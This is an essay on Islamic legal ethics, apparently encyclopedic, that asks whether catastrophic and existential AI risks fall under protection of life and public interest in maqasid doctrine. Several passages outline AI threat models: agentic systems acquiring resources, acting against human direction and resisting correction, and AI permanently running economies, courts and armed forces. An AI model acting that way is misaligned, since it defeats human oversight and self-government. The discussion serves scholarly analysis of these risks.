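# Catastrophic and existential AI risk in Islamic legal ethics: protection of life and public interest

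## The purposes of Islamic law and the idea of AI catastrophe

Muslim jurists hold that the rules of Islamic law exist to serve human goods. Since the eleventh century, many have worked from a list of five, which they call the purposes of the law (maqasid al-sharia): religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. AI researchers have warned that advanced AI systems might kill very large numbers of people or end human control over human affairs. Few Muslim jurists have written directly about this warning, so analyzing it in Islamic legal terms mostly means applying old doctrine to a case that its founders never imagined.

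### Revealed law, jurisprudence and legal opinions

Sharia, in its strict sense, is the law that Muslims believe God revealed in the Quran and through the example of the Prophet Muhammad. They regard this law as free from error. Jurisprudence (fiqh) is the human effort to work out what it requires. The scholars who do this work make mistakes, and they have disagreed for centuries across several schools. A fatwa is one qualified jurist's answer to one question, and it does not bind people as a court's judgment does.

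An early story shows how much revelation leaves for jurists to interpret. The Prophet sent a group of his Companions to Banu Qurayza and told them to pray the afternoon prayer there. The time for the prayer nearly ran out on the road. Some of the group kept to his wording and meant to pray on arrival, however late. Others reasoned that he had only wanted them to hurry, and prayed on the way. Auda (2008), a specialist in the purposes of the law, writes in *Maqāṣid al-Sharīʿah* that the Prophet later approved both readings. He also cites a distinction from the Andalusian jurist al-Shatibi (d. 1388), who held that believers follow the letter by default in acts of worship, while jurists look to the purpose in worldly dealings. Rules about building and using AI fall among worldly dealings, so a jurist who asks about AI can begin from purposes.

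Jurists also decide new cases using legal maxims, short general rules they have distilled from many particular rulings. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, single out as especially relevant to AI the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. Jurists make exceptions when the harm is slight and the benefit is large.

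### Five goods in three tiers

Al-Juwayni (d. 1085) wrote the first legal treatise to sort the purposes of the law by how badly people need them. His student al-Ghazali (d. 1111) then put the five goods in the order that most later writers repeat: religion first, then life, intellect, lineage and property. He added that when two goods conflict in a practical case, the higher one prevails. Some jurists count honour as a sixth good, and Auda lists it with the rest in *What are Maqāṣid al-Shariah?*. Protection of life (hifz al-nafs) includes punishing killers, and in Auda's account it also covers people's health and their environment.

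Each good has interests of different urgency attached to it, and jurists rank these in three tiers.

- **Necessities (daruriyyat)** are the interests without which life and social order break down. The ban on alcohol belongs here, since jurists understand it as a protection for the mind.
- **Needs (hajiyyat)** make life workable. Auda's examples are marriage, trade and transport: nobody dies because one person chooses not to marry or travel.
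- **Embellishments (tahsiniyyat)** make life pleasant or refined, as perfume and a beautiful house do.

The test for a necessity is stricter than the everyday word suggests. This tier is also easy to confuse with an emergency (darura), because the Arabic words are closely related. An emergency temporarily suspends a prohibition, as when a starving traveller may eat pork, whereas the necessity tier ranks interests permanently.

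An interest's tier can depend on how many people it affects. Under a well-known maxim, jurists should treat a widespread need as a necessity. Auda gives the example of a worldwide economic crisis, in which the collapse of trade threatens lives and trade moves up a tier. The effect of scale matters for any argument about catastrophe, especially because, as Auda reports, modern critics fault the traditional theory for focusing on the individual's life and property and neglecting society's.

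AbuTaleb and colleagues have already applied the tiers to the question of whether an AI system may issue fatwas. They class easier access to religious information as an embellishment and the protection of religion from error as a necessity. They conclude that an AI system may look up and pass on settled rulings, but must not produce new ones or apply general rules to a particular person's circumstances. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the classification, which is open to challenge. They also observe that many Muslims who live as minorities have no scholar within reach, so their practical alternative to a machine's guidance is no guidance. For them, access looks more like a need than an embellishment. An argument that classes protection from AI catastrophe as a necessity will face similar scrutiny.

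### Benefit, harm and cases that no text mentions

Benefit (maslaha) and harm (mafsada) are technical terms in this literature. Al-Tufi (d. 1316) defined a benefit as whatever fulfils the purpose of the Legislator, meaning God. Al-Qarafi (d. 1285) wrote that a purpose is valid only if it leads to some good or averts some mischief. Together the two statements are circular, and the list of five goods gives them content. Al-Ghazali counted whatever safeguards the five as a benefit and whatever damages them as a harm. A profitable product is therefore not a benefit in the legal sense merely because people want to buy it.

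Jurists then ask whether the revealed texts endorse or reject a given benefit. If the texts do neither, jurists call it an unattested benefit (maslaha mursala). Auda opens his guide with a small girl who asks her father why he stops at a red light, and who keeps asking why until he has gone from the colour of the lamp to the danger to other people and finally to the justice of God. Auda uses the story to explain what a purpose is, but it also illustrates an unattested benefit, because a traffic code keeps people alive even though no verse or saying of the Prophet mentions traffic lights. Rules meant to avert an AI catastrophe would have to enter Islamic law on the same basis, because no revealed text mentions AI either.

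Classical jurists disagreed about how much weight such a benefit could carry in legal reasoning. Al-Ghazali used the purposes to explain rulings, for instance when he extended the ban on wine to every intoxicant, but he refused to treat them as an independent source of law. Nearly three centuries later, al-Shatibi called them the fundamentals of religion and the basic rules of the law. Most classical jurists kept benefit subordinate to scripture and analogy. A minority let it override particular inferences from the wording of a text, and many modern reformers hold some form of this view. Auda acknowledges that no scheme of the purposes, old or new, can claim to reproduce the original divine will, and that the modern ones reflect each scholar's own idea of reform. Placing AI risk under the protection of life is therefore a juristic argument, which other jurists may reject without denying anything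 in revelation.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or seriously harms very large numbers of people. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Three main routes lead to such events:

- **Misuse:** a person or group uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon, or to carry out a cyber attack on the networks that a society depends on.
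- **Loss of control:** AI systems act against human direction, and people cannot stop or correct them.
- **Gradual loss of human power:** people and institutions hand over work and decisions to AI systems one step at a time, with no attack and no rebellion, until they can no longer take them back.

Misuse needs little explanation because it involves a familiar kind of human culprit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the usual argument for loss of control in *What Is AI Safety?*. The argument is that as AI systems become more capable, they will also become more agentic, meaning roughly that they will be able to take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. Their goals will then probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because gathering resources is useful for almost any goal. Proponents support the claim about conflict with cases in which developers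 specified a reward badly or a system learned a different goal from the intended one. Each step is an empirical claim, and a jurist would want evidence for it before treating the danger as more than conjecture (wahm), a possibility too weakly supported to ground a ruling.

The outcomes need separating as well, because the law may judge them differently.

**Mass death** leaves survivors, so an engineered pandemic that killed several hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild. **Extinction** leaves no survivors. In **permanent loss of human control without mass death**, people go on living, perhaps in comfort, but never again decide how their world is run. This outcome counts as existential on the usual definition if the loss of prospects is drastic enough. Because nobody need die of it, it is the hardest of the three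 to fit under a doctrine about protecting life. The routes to catastrophe do not match the outcomes one to one. Loss of control, for example, might end in any of the three.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish between these outcomes. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reassesses two well-known publications of that year, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. In his summary, both assert that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The difference matters greatly to a jurist because destruction directly concerns the protection of life, while obsolescence might instead raise questions about intellect or human dignity. Classical doctrine has no ready answer to obsolescence. Technical authors have sometimes discussed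 losing control of future AI systems without directly discussing existential risk, as in a 2015 research agenda by Russell and colleagues that is surveyed in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

Two questions then arise for Islamic legal ethics. The first is whether these risks fall under the protection of life and whether averting them is a public interest (maslaha 'amma), a benefit that belongs to a whole community rather than to particular people. If so, the second is how much an uncertain harm weighs against benefits that people enjoy now. A jurist could answer yes to the first, for all three outcomes or only some, and still recommend no restriction because the harm seemed too doubtful.

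### What Muslim writing on AI covers

Most writing on AI and the purposes of Islamic law deals with more immediate issues, chiefly bias, privacy, medicine and religious rulings. Writers on Islamic finance, for instance, tend to permit AI provided banks correct for bias and obtain valid consent to use personal data.

Two literature reviews give an idea of what the field covers. Abdullah and Bashori (2026), in *Aligning AI with Islamic Values*, gathered 104 publications from 2016 to 2025 and found three main directions: designing AI frameworks on Islamic principles, examining the challenges and opportunities of using AI, and understanding its wider implications for human values. Ibrahim, Salleh and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Religion and Culture based AI Framework*, analysed 63 publications, 57 of them from 2023 or later. Keywords that occur together formed three clusters,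 one on education and governance, one on AI ethics and religion, and one on language models, fairness and bias. In their introduction, they list loss of human control among the major worries about AI, along with bias, opacity and breaches of privacy, but none of the keywords they report for the clusters refers to loss of control.

This evidence is only suggestive. Neither review includes a count of publications by type of danger. Both teams searched Scopus, an academic database, and Ibrahim and colleagues included only works in English, so the teams could easily have missed a fatwa or an Arabic treatise on AI catastrophe.

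Some work on nearer problems is also relevant to catastrophic risk. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) proposes a doctrine of "computational bayyina" (bayyina is legal proof), which would set out when a machine's probabilistic output is sufficient evidence and when precaution must adjust it. The paper's case concerns a single patient who may or may not be dead, but catastrophic risk raises the same difficulty of how to act on a probability when life is at stake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue on other grounds against a sharp division between the two kinds of problem. They treat work on bias and privacy and work on catastrophic harm as parts of one field, and they want researchers to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. The five goods fit this view, since a jurist can apply them to both a stolen identity and an engineered plague.

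AbuTaleb and colleagues come closest to a general treatment. They discuss fatwas, truth, liability, authorship, the environment and dependence on foreign infrastructure, and they invoke the protection of life for medical diagnosis and for facial recognition that helps to find missing children. They give no section to catastrophe or loss of control, and their account of liability leaves little room for loss of control. They argue that developers can constrain an AI system with guardrails, certainty thresholds and human approval, so harm generally comes from the decision to release an immature system rather than from an inherent inability to constrain it. This is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, but loss of control is the case in which those constraints fail. Elsewhere, though, they ask jurists to verify whether AI systems really are mere tools, and the features they list to check include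 autonomy and outputs that the programmer neither intended nor could foresee. A jurist who found such features might have to reconsider the account of liability too.

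## When a threat to life counts as a necessity

Jurists class an interest as a necessity when life and social order would break down without it. This definition doesn't specify how severe the breakdown must be, whose lives count, or whether a future danger is enough. Jurists answer these questions differently, and some AI scenarios threaten a necessity under some answers but not others.

### Al-Shatibi's definition

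In *The Reconciliation of the Fundamentals of Islamic Law*, al-Shatibi calls an interest necessary if people's welfare in this world and the next depends on it. Without it, worldly affairs fall into disorder, people suffer corruption, turmoil and loss of life, and they lose their reward in the next world. Losing an interest in the needs tier also causes suffering, but he describes this as hardship that stops short of destruction.

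The definition therefore includes disorder as well as death, and a society might fall into lasting disorder without many people dying of it. Al-Raysuni, in *Imam al-Shatibi's Theory of the Higher Objectives and Intents of Islamic Law*, also says that the more of a necessity people lack, the greater the corruption. Yusuf (2016), in *The Shari'ah's Necessary Universals*, reads the term more loosely, inferring that the necessities are whatever human beings require to live a good life. This is too broad, because marriage and trade also belong to a good life, and jurists usually class them as needs rather than necessities. On Yusuf's wording, almost any serious social effect of AI would qualify.

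Al-Shatibi divided the protection of each necessary good into two sides. One side builds up and sustains the good, as food, drink, clothing and housing do for life. The other side defends the good against whatever disrupts it or is likely to disrupt it. For life, his examples are retaliation (qisas), which entitles a murder victim's family to demand the killer's life, and blood money, which a killer's side pays as compensation.

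The words about likely disruption, which come from Imran Ahsan Khan Nyazee's English translation, matter for AI because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Al-Raysuni summarizes the same passage as covering present and anticipated harms, which is a weaker condition, since people can anticipate an event they think improbable. On either wording, al-Shatibi did not require anyone to wait for the harm to occur, but he did not say in this passage how likely the harm had to be.

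Jurists also disagreed about where life stands among the five goods. *Sejarah Kemunculan Teori Hifz al-Nafs dalam Maqasid Syari'at* (Mustaqim Roslan, 2024), a Malay-language history of the idea, traces the term "protection of life" to the philosopher al-'Amiri (d. 992), whose list began with life and ended with religion. Al-Juwayni and al-Ghazali put religion first, while al-Razi, al-Qarafi, al-Baydawi and al-Zarkashi put life first. The order of a list is not always a ranking, but these differences are a reason for jurists to hesitate before arguing that life must give way whenever a religious interest is at stake. Al-Shatibi, who put religion first, still let a sick worshipper omit the parts of the prayer that illness prevents.

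### Prevention before punishment

The Tunisian jurist Muhammad al-Tahir Ibn Ashur (d. 1973) set the threshold for a necessity more explicitly. His *Treatise on Maqasid al-Shari'ah* defines the necessary interests as those that a community must secure, for its members individually and collectively, if its social order is to function. Without them, the whole community disintegrates. By this he means that people sink into a bestial way of life, not that they become extinct, a fate he thought even the most barbarous peoples escape. Some communities that decline in this way do eventually disappear, because their members destroy one another or hostile nations come to dominate them.

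An AI disaster could therefore threaten a necessity without threatening to kill everyone. Researchers who study existential risk often treat extinction as the case that matters most, but a jurist who required a threat of extinction would be setting a much higher threshold than Ibn Ashur did.

For Ibn Ashur, protecting life means keeping people from ruin individually and collectively, because the human world consists of individuals, each with characteristics that the human world needs to survive. He also includes protection from certain grave injuries. Islamic law sets full blood money for the loss of some organs, even by accident, because the victim is left severely disabled. An epidemic that blinded or paralysed large numbers of people would therefore fall under the protection of life even if most of them recovered.

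Ibn Ashur disagrees most sharply with his predecessors about punishment. According to Mustaqim Roslan, al-Juwayni explained the protection of life in terms of retaliation, which deters would-be killers and stops past offenders from killing again. Ibn Ashur calls retaliation the weakest means of protecting life, since it only partly makes up for a loss that has already happened. He considers preventing the harm the most important means. His main example is fighting epidemics, and he cites the caliph 'Umar's decision to keep an army out of plague-stricken Syria.

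His argument becomes stronger as the number of possible deaths grows, although he did not develop it in this direction. A court can execute a murderer only once, whether he killed one person or a million. The designer of a pandemic may die in it before he can be punished. If humans lose control of an AI system, no one may have intended the deaths, so retaliation would have no obvious target, and deterrence would work only on the people who built or released the system. A legal order that relied on punishment would therefore do almost nothing to prevent the largest dangers.

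### Whose lives the law protects

Ibn Ashur restricts protection to lives that Islamic law treats as immune. He notes that classical law sentences a married adulterer to death by stoning, even though it ranks protecting lineage below protecting life. The restriction also raises an older dispute about people who are neither Muslims nor under Muslim rule.

Şentürk (2002), in *Adamiyyah and 'Ismah*, describes two positions on inviolability ('isma), the legal protection of a person's life and other basic interests. Abu Hanifa (d. 767) and his followers, the Hanafis, held that people have it because they are human. Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ibn Hanbal, after whom the other three Sunni schools are named, held that people gain it through Islamic faith or through a pact of security with the Muslim state. Some scholars in each of these three schools sided with the Hanafis.

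Şentürk argues that, on the Hanafi position, individual Muslims and the Muslim state must defend the rights of every human being. On the other position, the state owes protection only to its own citizens, Muslim and non-Muslim. He wants Muslims to revive the Hanafi position. Sharawi's *The Inviolability of the Non-Muslims in Islamic Law* (2020) also defends it, and maintains that classical jurists had already accepted religious communities outside the Abrahamic family. Both men are advocates as well as historians, so their confidence in the universal reading calls for some caution, though both acknowledge the opposing view.

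The formula that Şentürk cites from the Hanafi jurist al-Marghinani (d. 1197) concerns only the inviolability that makes killing a sin. Hanafi jurists distinguished this from the inviolability that entitles a victim's family to compensation, which depended on the victim living in territory under Muslim rule. A Hanafi could therefore condemn a killing abroad without holding that a Muslim court owed the family anything. The first kind of inviolability is more relevant to preventing a catastrophe.

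The dispute hardly matters for AI risk if the danger is a worldwide pandemic, which would kill Muslims, citizens of Muslim states and people protected by treaty along with everyone else, and so would threaten immune lives on any definition. It would matter if the danger fell only on a foreign population, for instance if a company in a Muslim country sold an AI system that others might use to disable a distant country's water supply. A Hanafi jurist would count those lives directly. A jurist who required a pact might reach the same result by treating the United Nations Charter as a pact of security with its member states, but this would extend the classical doctrine, and another jurist could refuse to do so.

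### Killing one person and killing everyone

Qur'an 5:32 follows the story of Adam's two sons, one of whom murders the other. In the verse, God decrees to the Children of Israel that whoever kills a person, except in return for murder or for spreading corruption in the land, is like someone who has killed all mankind, and that whoever saves a life is like someone who has saved all mankind.

Muslims usually quote the verse for its view of what one person is worth. A person's life is not worth less because billions of other people exist. This fits Ibn Ashur's claim that each soul contributes something the human world needs. It is also a reason not to treat a handful of deaths from a faulty AI product as negligible beside the product's benefits.

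The same verse can also support an objection to special concern with catastrophe. If killing one person is like killing everyone, a plague that kills a hundred million people seems no worse than a single murder. A jurist would then have no reason to rank dangers by how many people they kill.

The objection reads too much into the verse's comparison. The early exegete Mujahid (d. about 722), whose view al-Tabari recorded in his commentary on the Quran, took the first half of the verse to mean that someone who murders one person already faces hell and would face nothing worse for murdering everybody. On this reading, the verse compares the guilt of killers, not the number of deaths, so it doesn't help a health ministry decide whether to spend its budget on a disease that kills ten people or on one that kills ten million.

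Strict equality would also be an odd rule for rescuers, because a crew that could reach either one trapped person or thirty would have no reason to go to the thirty. That is hard to reconcile with the rule Ibn Ashur takes from al-'Izz ibn 'Abd al-Salam (d. 1262), under which jurists must prefer the weightier benefit and remove the weightier harm. They may choose freely only when the options are equal in every respect and they have searched thoroughly without finding a reason to prefer either.

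His illustration is a man who falls onto a crowd of injured people. If he stays, he kills the person beneath him, and if he moves, he kills someone else. Some jurists said that he must stay, others that he may choose. Because the example sets one life against one life, it shows neither that numbers are irrelevant nor that they always decide the matter. Better evidence on numbers is Ibn Ashur's remark that jurists should secure the necessary goods for every individual and, all the more, for the community as a whole.

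The verse applies more directly to the choice of means. Suppose a government could make a pandemic less likely by knowingly letting an innocent person die in an experiment. Officials could not dismiss that death as trivial compared with the millions they hoped to save, because the verse compares the unjust killing of one person to the killing of all. A jurist can therefore accept that a larger disaster is worse and still refuse to permit killing as an ordinary method of preventing it.

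### Why a necessity is not always an emergency

Qur'an 2:173 absolves the starving traveller who eats forbidden meat in an emergency (darura), provided that he neither craves it nor goes too far. Al-Shatibi explained this permission by ranking the interests involved. The ban on impure food protects decency, which completes a good life, but people must be alive to benefit from it. Jurists should therefore not enforce a rule that completes an interest if enforcing it would destroy the interest itself. In a passage that Ibn Ashur quotes, al-Shatibi went further and held that a person in danger of death must eat.

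Jurists attach conditions to the permission. The danger must be real, so a traveller with a full bag of bread may not eat pork just because he fears running out next month. It must also be pressing, meaning that death or grave injury will come soon unless he acts. He must have no lawful alternative, such as buying food at a nearby farm. And he may take only as much as he needs, for as long as he needs it.

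The Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, codified some of these rules as general articles. Necessity makes forbidden things permissible, but only as far as the necessity requires, and it does not cancel another person's rights. So a hungry man who eats someone else's bread must pay for it afterwards. Jurists also forbid a person under threat to save his own life by killing an innocent person.

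These conditions determine whether someone may break a rule now, not which tier a good belongs to. Ibn Ashur makes this distinction when he remarks that some interests may belong to the necessity tier without amounting to an "imperative need", his translator's phrase for an emergency.

Suppose researchers expect AI systems released three years from now to give real help to anyone trying to make a dangerous virus. The danger concerns a necessity because it threatens life. But no deaths are imminent, and governments have lawful options, including licences, safety tests and limits on who may use the systems. Officials therefore could not plead emergency to search private messages without lawful grounds or to seize a company's computers without paying for them.

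Milder measures would not need necessity as a justification, because rulers can restrict normally permissible acts when those acts harm other people. Ibn Ashur recalls that 'Umar forced traders who were hoarding food to sell it, although buying and selling are normally voluntary. A jurist could similarly defend a licensing rule for powerful AI systems as an ordinary regulation that serves a very important good.

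The requirement that a danger be pressing is difficult to apply, however, when a decision cannot be reversed. A company that publishes an AI system for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, even if the harm takes years to appear. A jurist might argue that the danger becomes pressing when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. That would be a natural development of the doctrine, since a traveller need not wait until he is too weak to lift the food. But somebody can almost always claim that a last chance is about to pass, so a power meant for rare crises could become permanent. The main limit on that power would have to be the requirement that no lawful alternative exist.

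### An engineered epidemic

When a new case has no precedent, Ibn Ashur advises scholars to ask which general class of benefit it belongs to before they look for a single similar ruling. The general classes rest on many texts, whereas a single analogy can fail because its evidence is weak, the jurist has misidentified the reason for the old ruling, or the two cases are not really alike. Neither Ibn Ashur nor al-Shatibi discussed AI, so sorting AI dangers by Ibn Ashur's method applies their definitions to a new subject.

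An epidemic that someone designed with the help of an AI system would be the easiest case. Ibn Ashur's chief example of protecting life is preventing epidemics, and his reasoning doesn't depend on whether the disease is natural or designed. Designing one would be a crime, so the penalties for killing would also apply.

Whether a danger threatens a necessity still depends on its severity. An engineered cold that kept people at home for three days would cause hardship and economic loss but would not threaten a necessity. A disease that infected most of a country and killed one in a hundred of those infected would threaten life on both of al-Shatibi's sides, directly through death and indirectly through the absence of the people who grow food and staff hospitals.

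The threat to a necessity would exist before the emergency began. Before any outbreak, a government could require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous genetic material. Once a disease was spreading, the government might have grounds for measures that the law would otherwise forbid, such as entering homes without permission to find the sick, but it would have to stop when the danger passed.

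### Hospitals without power

A cyber attack on a power grid kills fewer people directly than a virus does. Al-Shatibi's list of what sustains life includes food, drink, clothing and housing, but not electricity. Cities now depend on electricity for most of these, since they use it to pump water, refrigerate food and heat homes. A jurist would protect it as a means of preserving life, without having to claim that it is one of the five goods.

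Ibn Ashur distinguishes obvious benefits such as eating, which people pursue without being told to, from less obvious ones such as paved roads and night watchmen. People don't pursue the less obvious benefits by instinct and rarely appreciate them until they lose them, so the law has to require them. Securing a power station against intrusion is a good modern example, since few citizens would ask for it but most would notice its absence if the power went out.

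The tier of a power failure depends on how long it lasts and what else still works. An hour-long blackout is a nuisance, but one lasting several weeks in winter, with hospitals, water pumps and payment systems also down, would endanger patients' lives within hours and many other people's within days. It would also disable the police and courts, which Ibn Ashur places in the needs tier as supports for the necessities.

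According to al-Raysuni, al-Shatibi held that an imbalance among the needs does not necessarily upset the necessities, but a complete imbalance among the needs may upset them in part. Al-Shatibi compared the tiers below the necessities to the land around a sanctuary, where a man who grazes his animals near the boundary is liable to end up inside it. On this reasoning, a jurist could call for strong protection of hospital networks well before anyone had shown that a particular breach would kill.

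The attack would also quickly create emergencies. A doctor who had lost access to patient records might have to send a patient's details to another hospital over an unprotected line. Medical privacy normally forbids this. But privacy is an interest that completes the treatment of the sick, and al-Shatibi's rule about completing interests would let her set it aside if the patient would otherwise die.

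### Mass unemployment

If AI systems took over most paid work, the immediate loss would be wages. Al-Shatibi's texts leave some doubt about how to class this loss, because he called the contract of hire "necessary or a matter of need" without choosing between them. Ibn Ashur reports that legal theorists usually class sale, leasing and profit-sharing partnerships as needs rather than necessities.

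Displacement alone would not be a legal wrong either. Ibn Ashur discusses a trader who loses business because someone else enters the same trade. Their interests conflict, and the law favours the freedom to trade. A newcomer who sets out to ruin a rival sins, but nobody may forbid him to sell. A company that replaces its clerks with an AI system resembles the newcomer, at least if it does so to cut costs and not to hurt the clerks.

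Mass unemployment would move from the needs to the necessities if it caused hunger. People without wages can still eat if relatives, charity or the state supports them. In a rich economy with generous public support, mass unemployment would cause boredom, lost status and perhaps unrest, most of which belongs among the needs. In a poor country without such support, the same loss of jobs could leave families without food or shelter, which are al-Shatibi's examples of what sustains life. Auda's worldwide economic crisis, in which the collapse of trade threatens lives, is much closer to the second case.

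The same technology could therefore threaten a necessity in one place and a need in another, depending mainly on what governments did about income. A jurist who wanted to restrict AI to protect life would have to explain why feeding the unemployed would not be enough.

### Permanent disempowerment without deaths

In the hardest case, AI systems permanently run the economy, the courts and the armed forces, while people stay healthy and comfortable. A jurist who considers this a terrible loss still has to identify which good people have lost.

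**Life** is the first candidate. Ibn Ashur lists domination by enemies among the dangers to a community that has lost its necessary interests. People under an AI system they could not stop would also depend on it for survival. It could stop feeding them at any time, and they could not defend their food supply, so they would have lost control over both of al-Shatibi's sides of protection. Some modern writers give nafs, the Arabic word usually translated here as "life", a broader meaning. *Maqasid Al Shariah A Civilizational Perspective*, for example, has a section on preserving and refining the "Holistic Self and its Intellect".

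But the classical examples count against this placement. People with food, housing and security have what al-Shatibi listed as needed to sustain life, and no court could assess blood money for someone who was alive and well. The law of slavery is even harder to reconcile with it, because classical jurists accepted that a person could be under another's command and still be alive and protected from murder. Al-Shatibi put the arrangements by which slaves sought their freedom in the lowest tier, among the embellishments. Few jurists today would defend that ranking, but it shows that he did not treat the loss of self-direction as a loss of life. The argument from insecurity survives this objection, but only as an argument that disempowerment might lead to deaths later, so it fails if people's comfort is guaranteed to last.

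**Another of the five goods**, intellect or property, might fit better. Ibn Ashur writes that disorder in the minds of a whole community brings total and devastating evil, so people who had stopped exercising judgment might have suffered a loss of intellect. But his examples are alcohol, opium and other drugs, and people without power can still think clearly about lacking it. Property might fit if the community's wealth passes to the machines or their owners without compensation, but a gradual handover might consist entirely of fair purchases, which would involve no such loss.

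Religion is the most surprising candidate and has the most direct textual support. For Ibn Ashur, protecting religion at the level of the community includes defending Muslim land and sovereignty and preserving the means of Islamic learning. Permanent rule by AI systems would end that sovereignty. This argument protects Muslims as Muslims and gives no independent weight to other people's self-government. Its defenders must also explain why millions of Muslims living as minorities under non-Muslim governments have not lost the good of religion. They could answer that these Muslims still share in human government as citizens, but then the argument rests on human self-rule rather than Muslim sovereignty.

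**Stewardship and dignity** are the most natural terms for the loss. Şentürk quotes the Hanafi jurist 'Abd al-'Aziz al-Bukhari (d. 1330), who defined human beings as created to worship God, to represent him on earth by establishing his laws, and to carry the divine trust. In another article, Şentürk treats the question of what a human being is as the first step in explaining why humans are inviolable. Permanently powerless people could still pray, but it is hard to see how they could establish God's laws. Qur'an 17:70, in which God declares that he has honoured the children of Adam, adds dignity to the argument. Erkoç Baydar (2024) notes that Islamic thought has several words for dignity, including karama (honour) and 'isma, the inviolability over which the schools disagreed.

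One theological reply is that God appointed human beings as stewards, so a machine cannot dismiss them. A prisoner remains morally responsible although he controls almost nothing. Al-Raysuni reports unanimous agreement that Islamic law does not require what is beyond human capacity, so powerless people would simply owe God less. This reply shows that they would keep their moral status, but not that it is permissible to make them powerless, just as a prisoner's moral status does not make it permissible to lock him up for no reason.

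The greater problem is that stewardship and dignity are not among the five necessities. Some jurists added honour as a sixth, but they meant protection from slander and insult, and Ibn Ashur moved even that down to the tier of needs. He also denied that a severe penalty proves an interest necessary. A jurist who wanted to add human stewardship would have to show that many separate rulings point to it, as al-Shatibi claimed to have done for the five.

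There may be a simpler way to establish a necessity than adding to the list. Ibn Ashur defines necessity by whether a community keeps a working order of the kind that God intended for it, so a threat need not cause deaths to meet his definition. In his discussion of lineage, he writes that the real necessities are the existence of human individuals and "the proper management of their affairs". The remark is limited evidence because he was explaining why a society does not strictly need to know who everybody's father is, but it does treat the management of human affairs as necessary alongside survival.

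Permanent disempowerment could then threaten a necessity even if it threatened nobody's life. The jurist would have to show that the machines' order was defective by the law's standards, and material comfort would not settle the question. If the machines ran hospitals well, kept the peace and left people free to worship, he would have to argue that human beings ought to govern themselves even when something else could govern them more efficiently. Al-Bukhari's definition of the human being gives him a premise for that argument, which the traditional list of five goods does not.

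## Individual, communal and human-wide interests

Preventing an AI catastrophe seems an obvious example of a public interest, a benefit shared by a whole community. Jurists also use public interest to justify making some people give things up, so it matters which benefits qualify and who counts as the public.

### What makes an interest public

Something is a public interest only if it serves at least one of the five goods, however many people want it. In *فقه المصلحة وتطبيقاته المعاصرة*, a 1993 lecture on benefit in Islamic law and its modern applications, Husayn Hamid Hassan concludes from al-Ghazali's definition of benefit that people may consider something beneficial that is harmful under the law. He says they are then following desires that custom has led them to see as benefits.

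Ibn Ashur defined a general benefit as one that serves the whole community or most of it, and that concerns individuals only as parts of the whole. A public interest is therefore not the sum of legitimate private interests. His example is protecting valuable goods from fire and flood. A warehouse of grain has an owner, but as long as the grain exists, other people can hope to buy it, inherit it or receive it as a gift. A particular benefit serves individuals first and the community indirectly, as when a court protects a spendthrift's property by stopping him from wasting it.

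If ten million people each save an hour a week by using an AI system, the total is large, but each hour belongs to the person who saves it. Protection against an engineered epidemic cannot be divided this way, because each person's safety depends on what happens to everyone else. A jurist could still count the saved hours as a public benefit if they changed what the community could do, for example by shortening the wait to see a doctor.

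The ruler's own interest is separate from that of his subjects. Under a maxim that the Majalla repeats, his acts towards them must serve their interests, and classical jurists compared him to the guardian of an orphan's property. Hanafi jurists called claims that serve the general benefit "rights of God". 'Abd al-'Aziz al-Bukhari explained that the name was meant partly to stop any tyrant from treating such a claim as his own. The name does not mean that God benefits. In a passage quoted in Al-Furqan's *The Fundamentals Principles of the Science of Maqāšid*, al-Razi writes that God nurtures his servants for their benefit, not his own.

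The majority's interest is harder to distinguish from the public's, because jurists often accept a benefit to most people as a general one. But a majority can also be one party to a dispute. If 80 percent of a town would gain by seizing the farms of the other 20 percent, the seizure is still not a benefit that the whole town shares.

### Everyone, most people and one person

Al-Ghazali sorted benefits by how many people they reach in *Shifāʾ al-ghalīl fī bayān al-shubah waʾl-mukhīl wa-masālik al-taʿlīl* (1971), a treatise on legal reasoning that he wrote before his better-known *al-Mustasfa*. Hassan says al-Ghazali was the only theorist to divide benefits this way. *Al-Maslahah (Public Interest) with Special Reference to al-Imam al-Ghazali* (Laludin and Ali, 2006) translates the highest level as benefits that concern "all humanity", though the Arabic phrase refers to all of creation.

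One of his two examples at this level is the execution of a man who preaches a religious innovation, provided it is preponderantly probable that he will do harm and the harm has become general. The other is the execution of a secret unbeliever who passes as a Muslim, even if he repents after the authorities catch him.

The example of a benefit to most people is making craftsmen pay for goods they say they have lost, such as cloth that a customer left with a tailor. This protects people who hand over their goods. There are many of them, but as Hassan points out, they are not the whole Muslim community or all of creation.

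Al-Ghazali put benefits to one person in a rare case at the lowest level. For example, a judge might dissolve the marriage of a woman whose husband has disappeared, or let a divorced woman whose periods come very far apart count months instead of menstrual cycles, so that she does not have to wait years to remarry.

Al-Ghazali accepted benefits at all three levels as grounds for a ruling, as long as they fitted the general pattern of the law and contradicted no text. Hassan cites this passage to correct some later writers, who claimed that al-Ghazali required every unattested benefit to be universal. In *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali did require a benefit to be necessary, certain and universal, but he set this stricter test for a case in which soldiers would have to kill innocent captives.

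The number of people who benefit therefore matters mainly when benefits conflict. Hassan's example is again the craftsmen, whose interest in avoiding liability gives way to the wider interest of the people who own the goods. *The Theory of al-Masalih al-Mursalah in Islamic Law* (Mtupah, 1990) lists extent as only one of three things to compare, along with importance and the assurance that the benefit will follow. *The Ninth Source*, an English account of the same doctrine, adds duration, so a lasting benefit takes priority over a temporary one.

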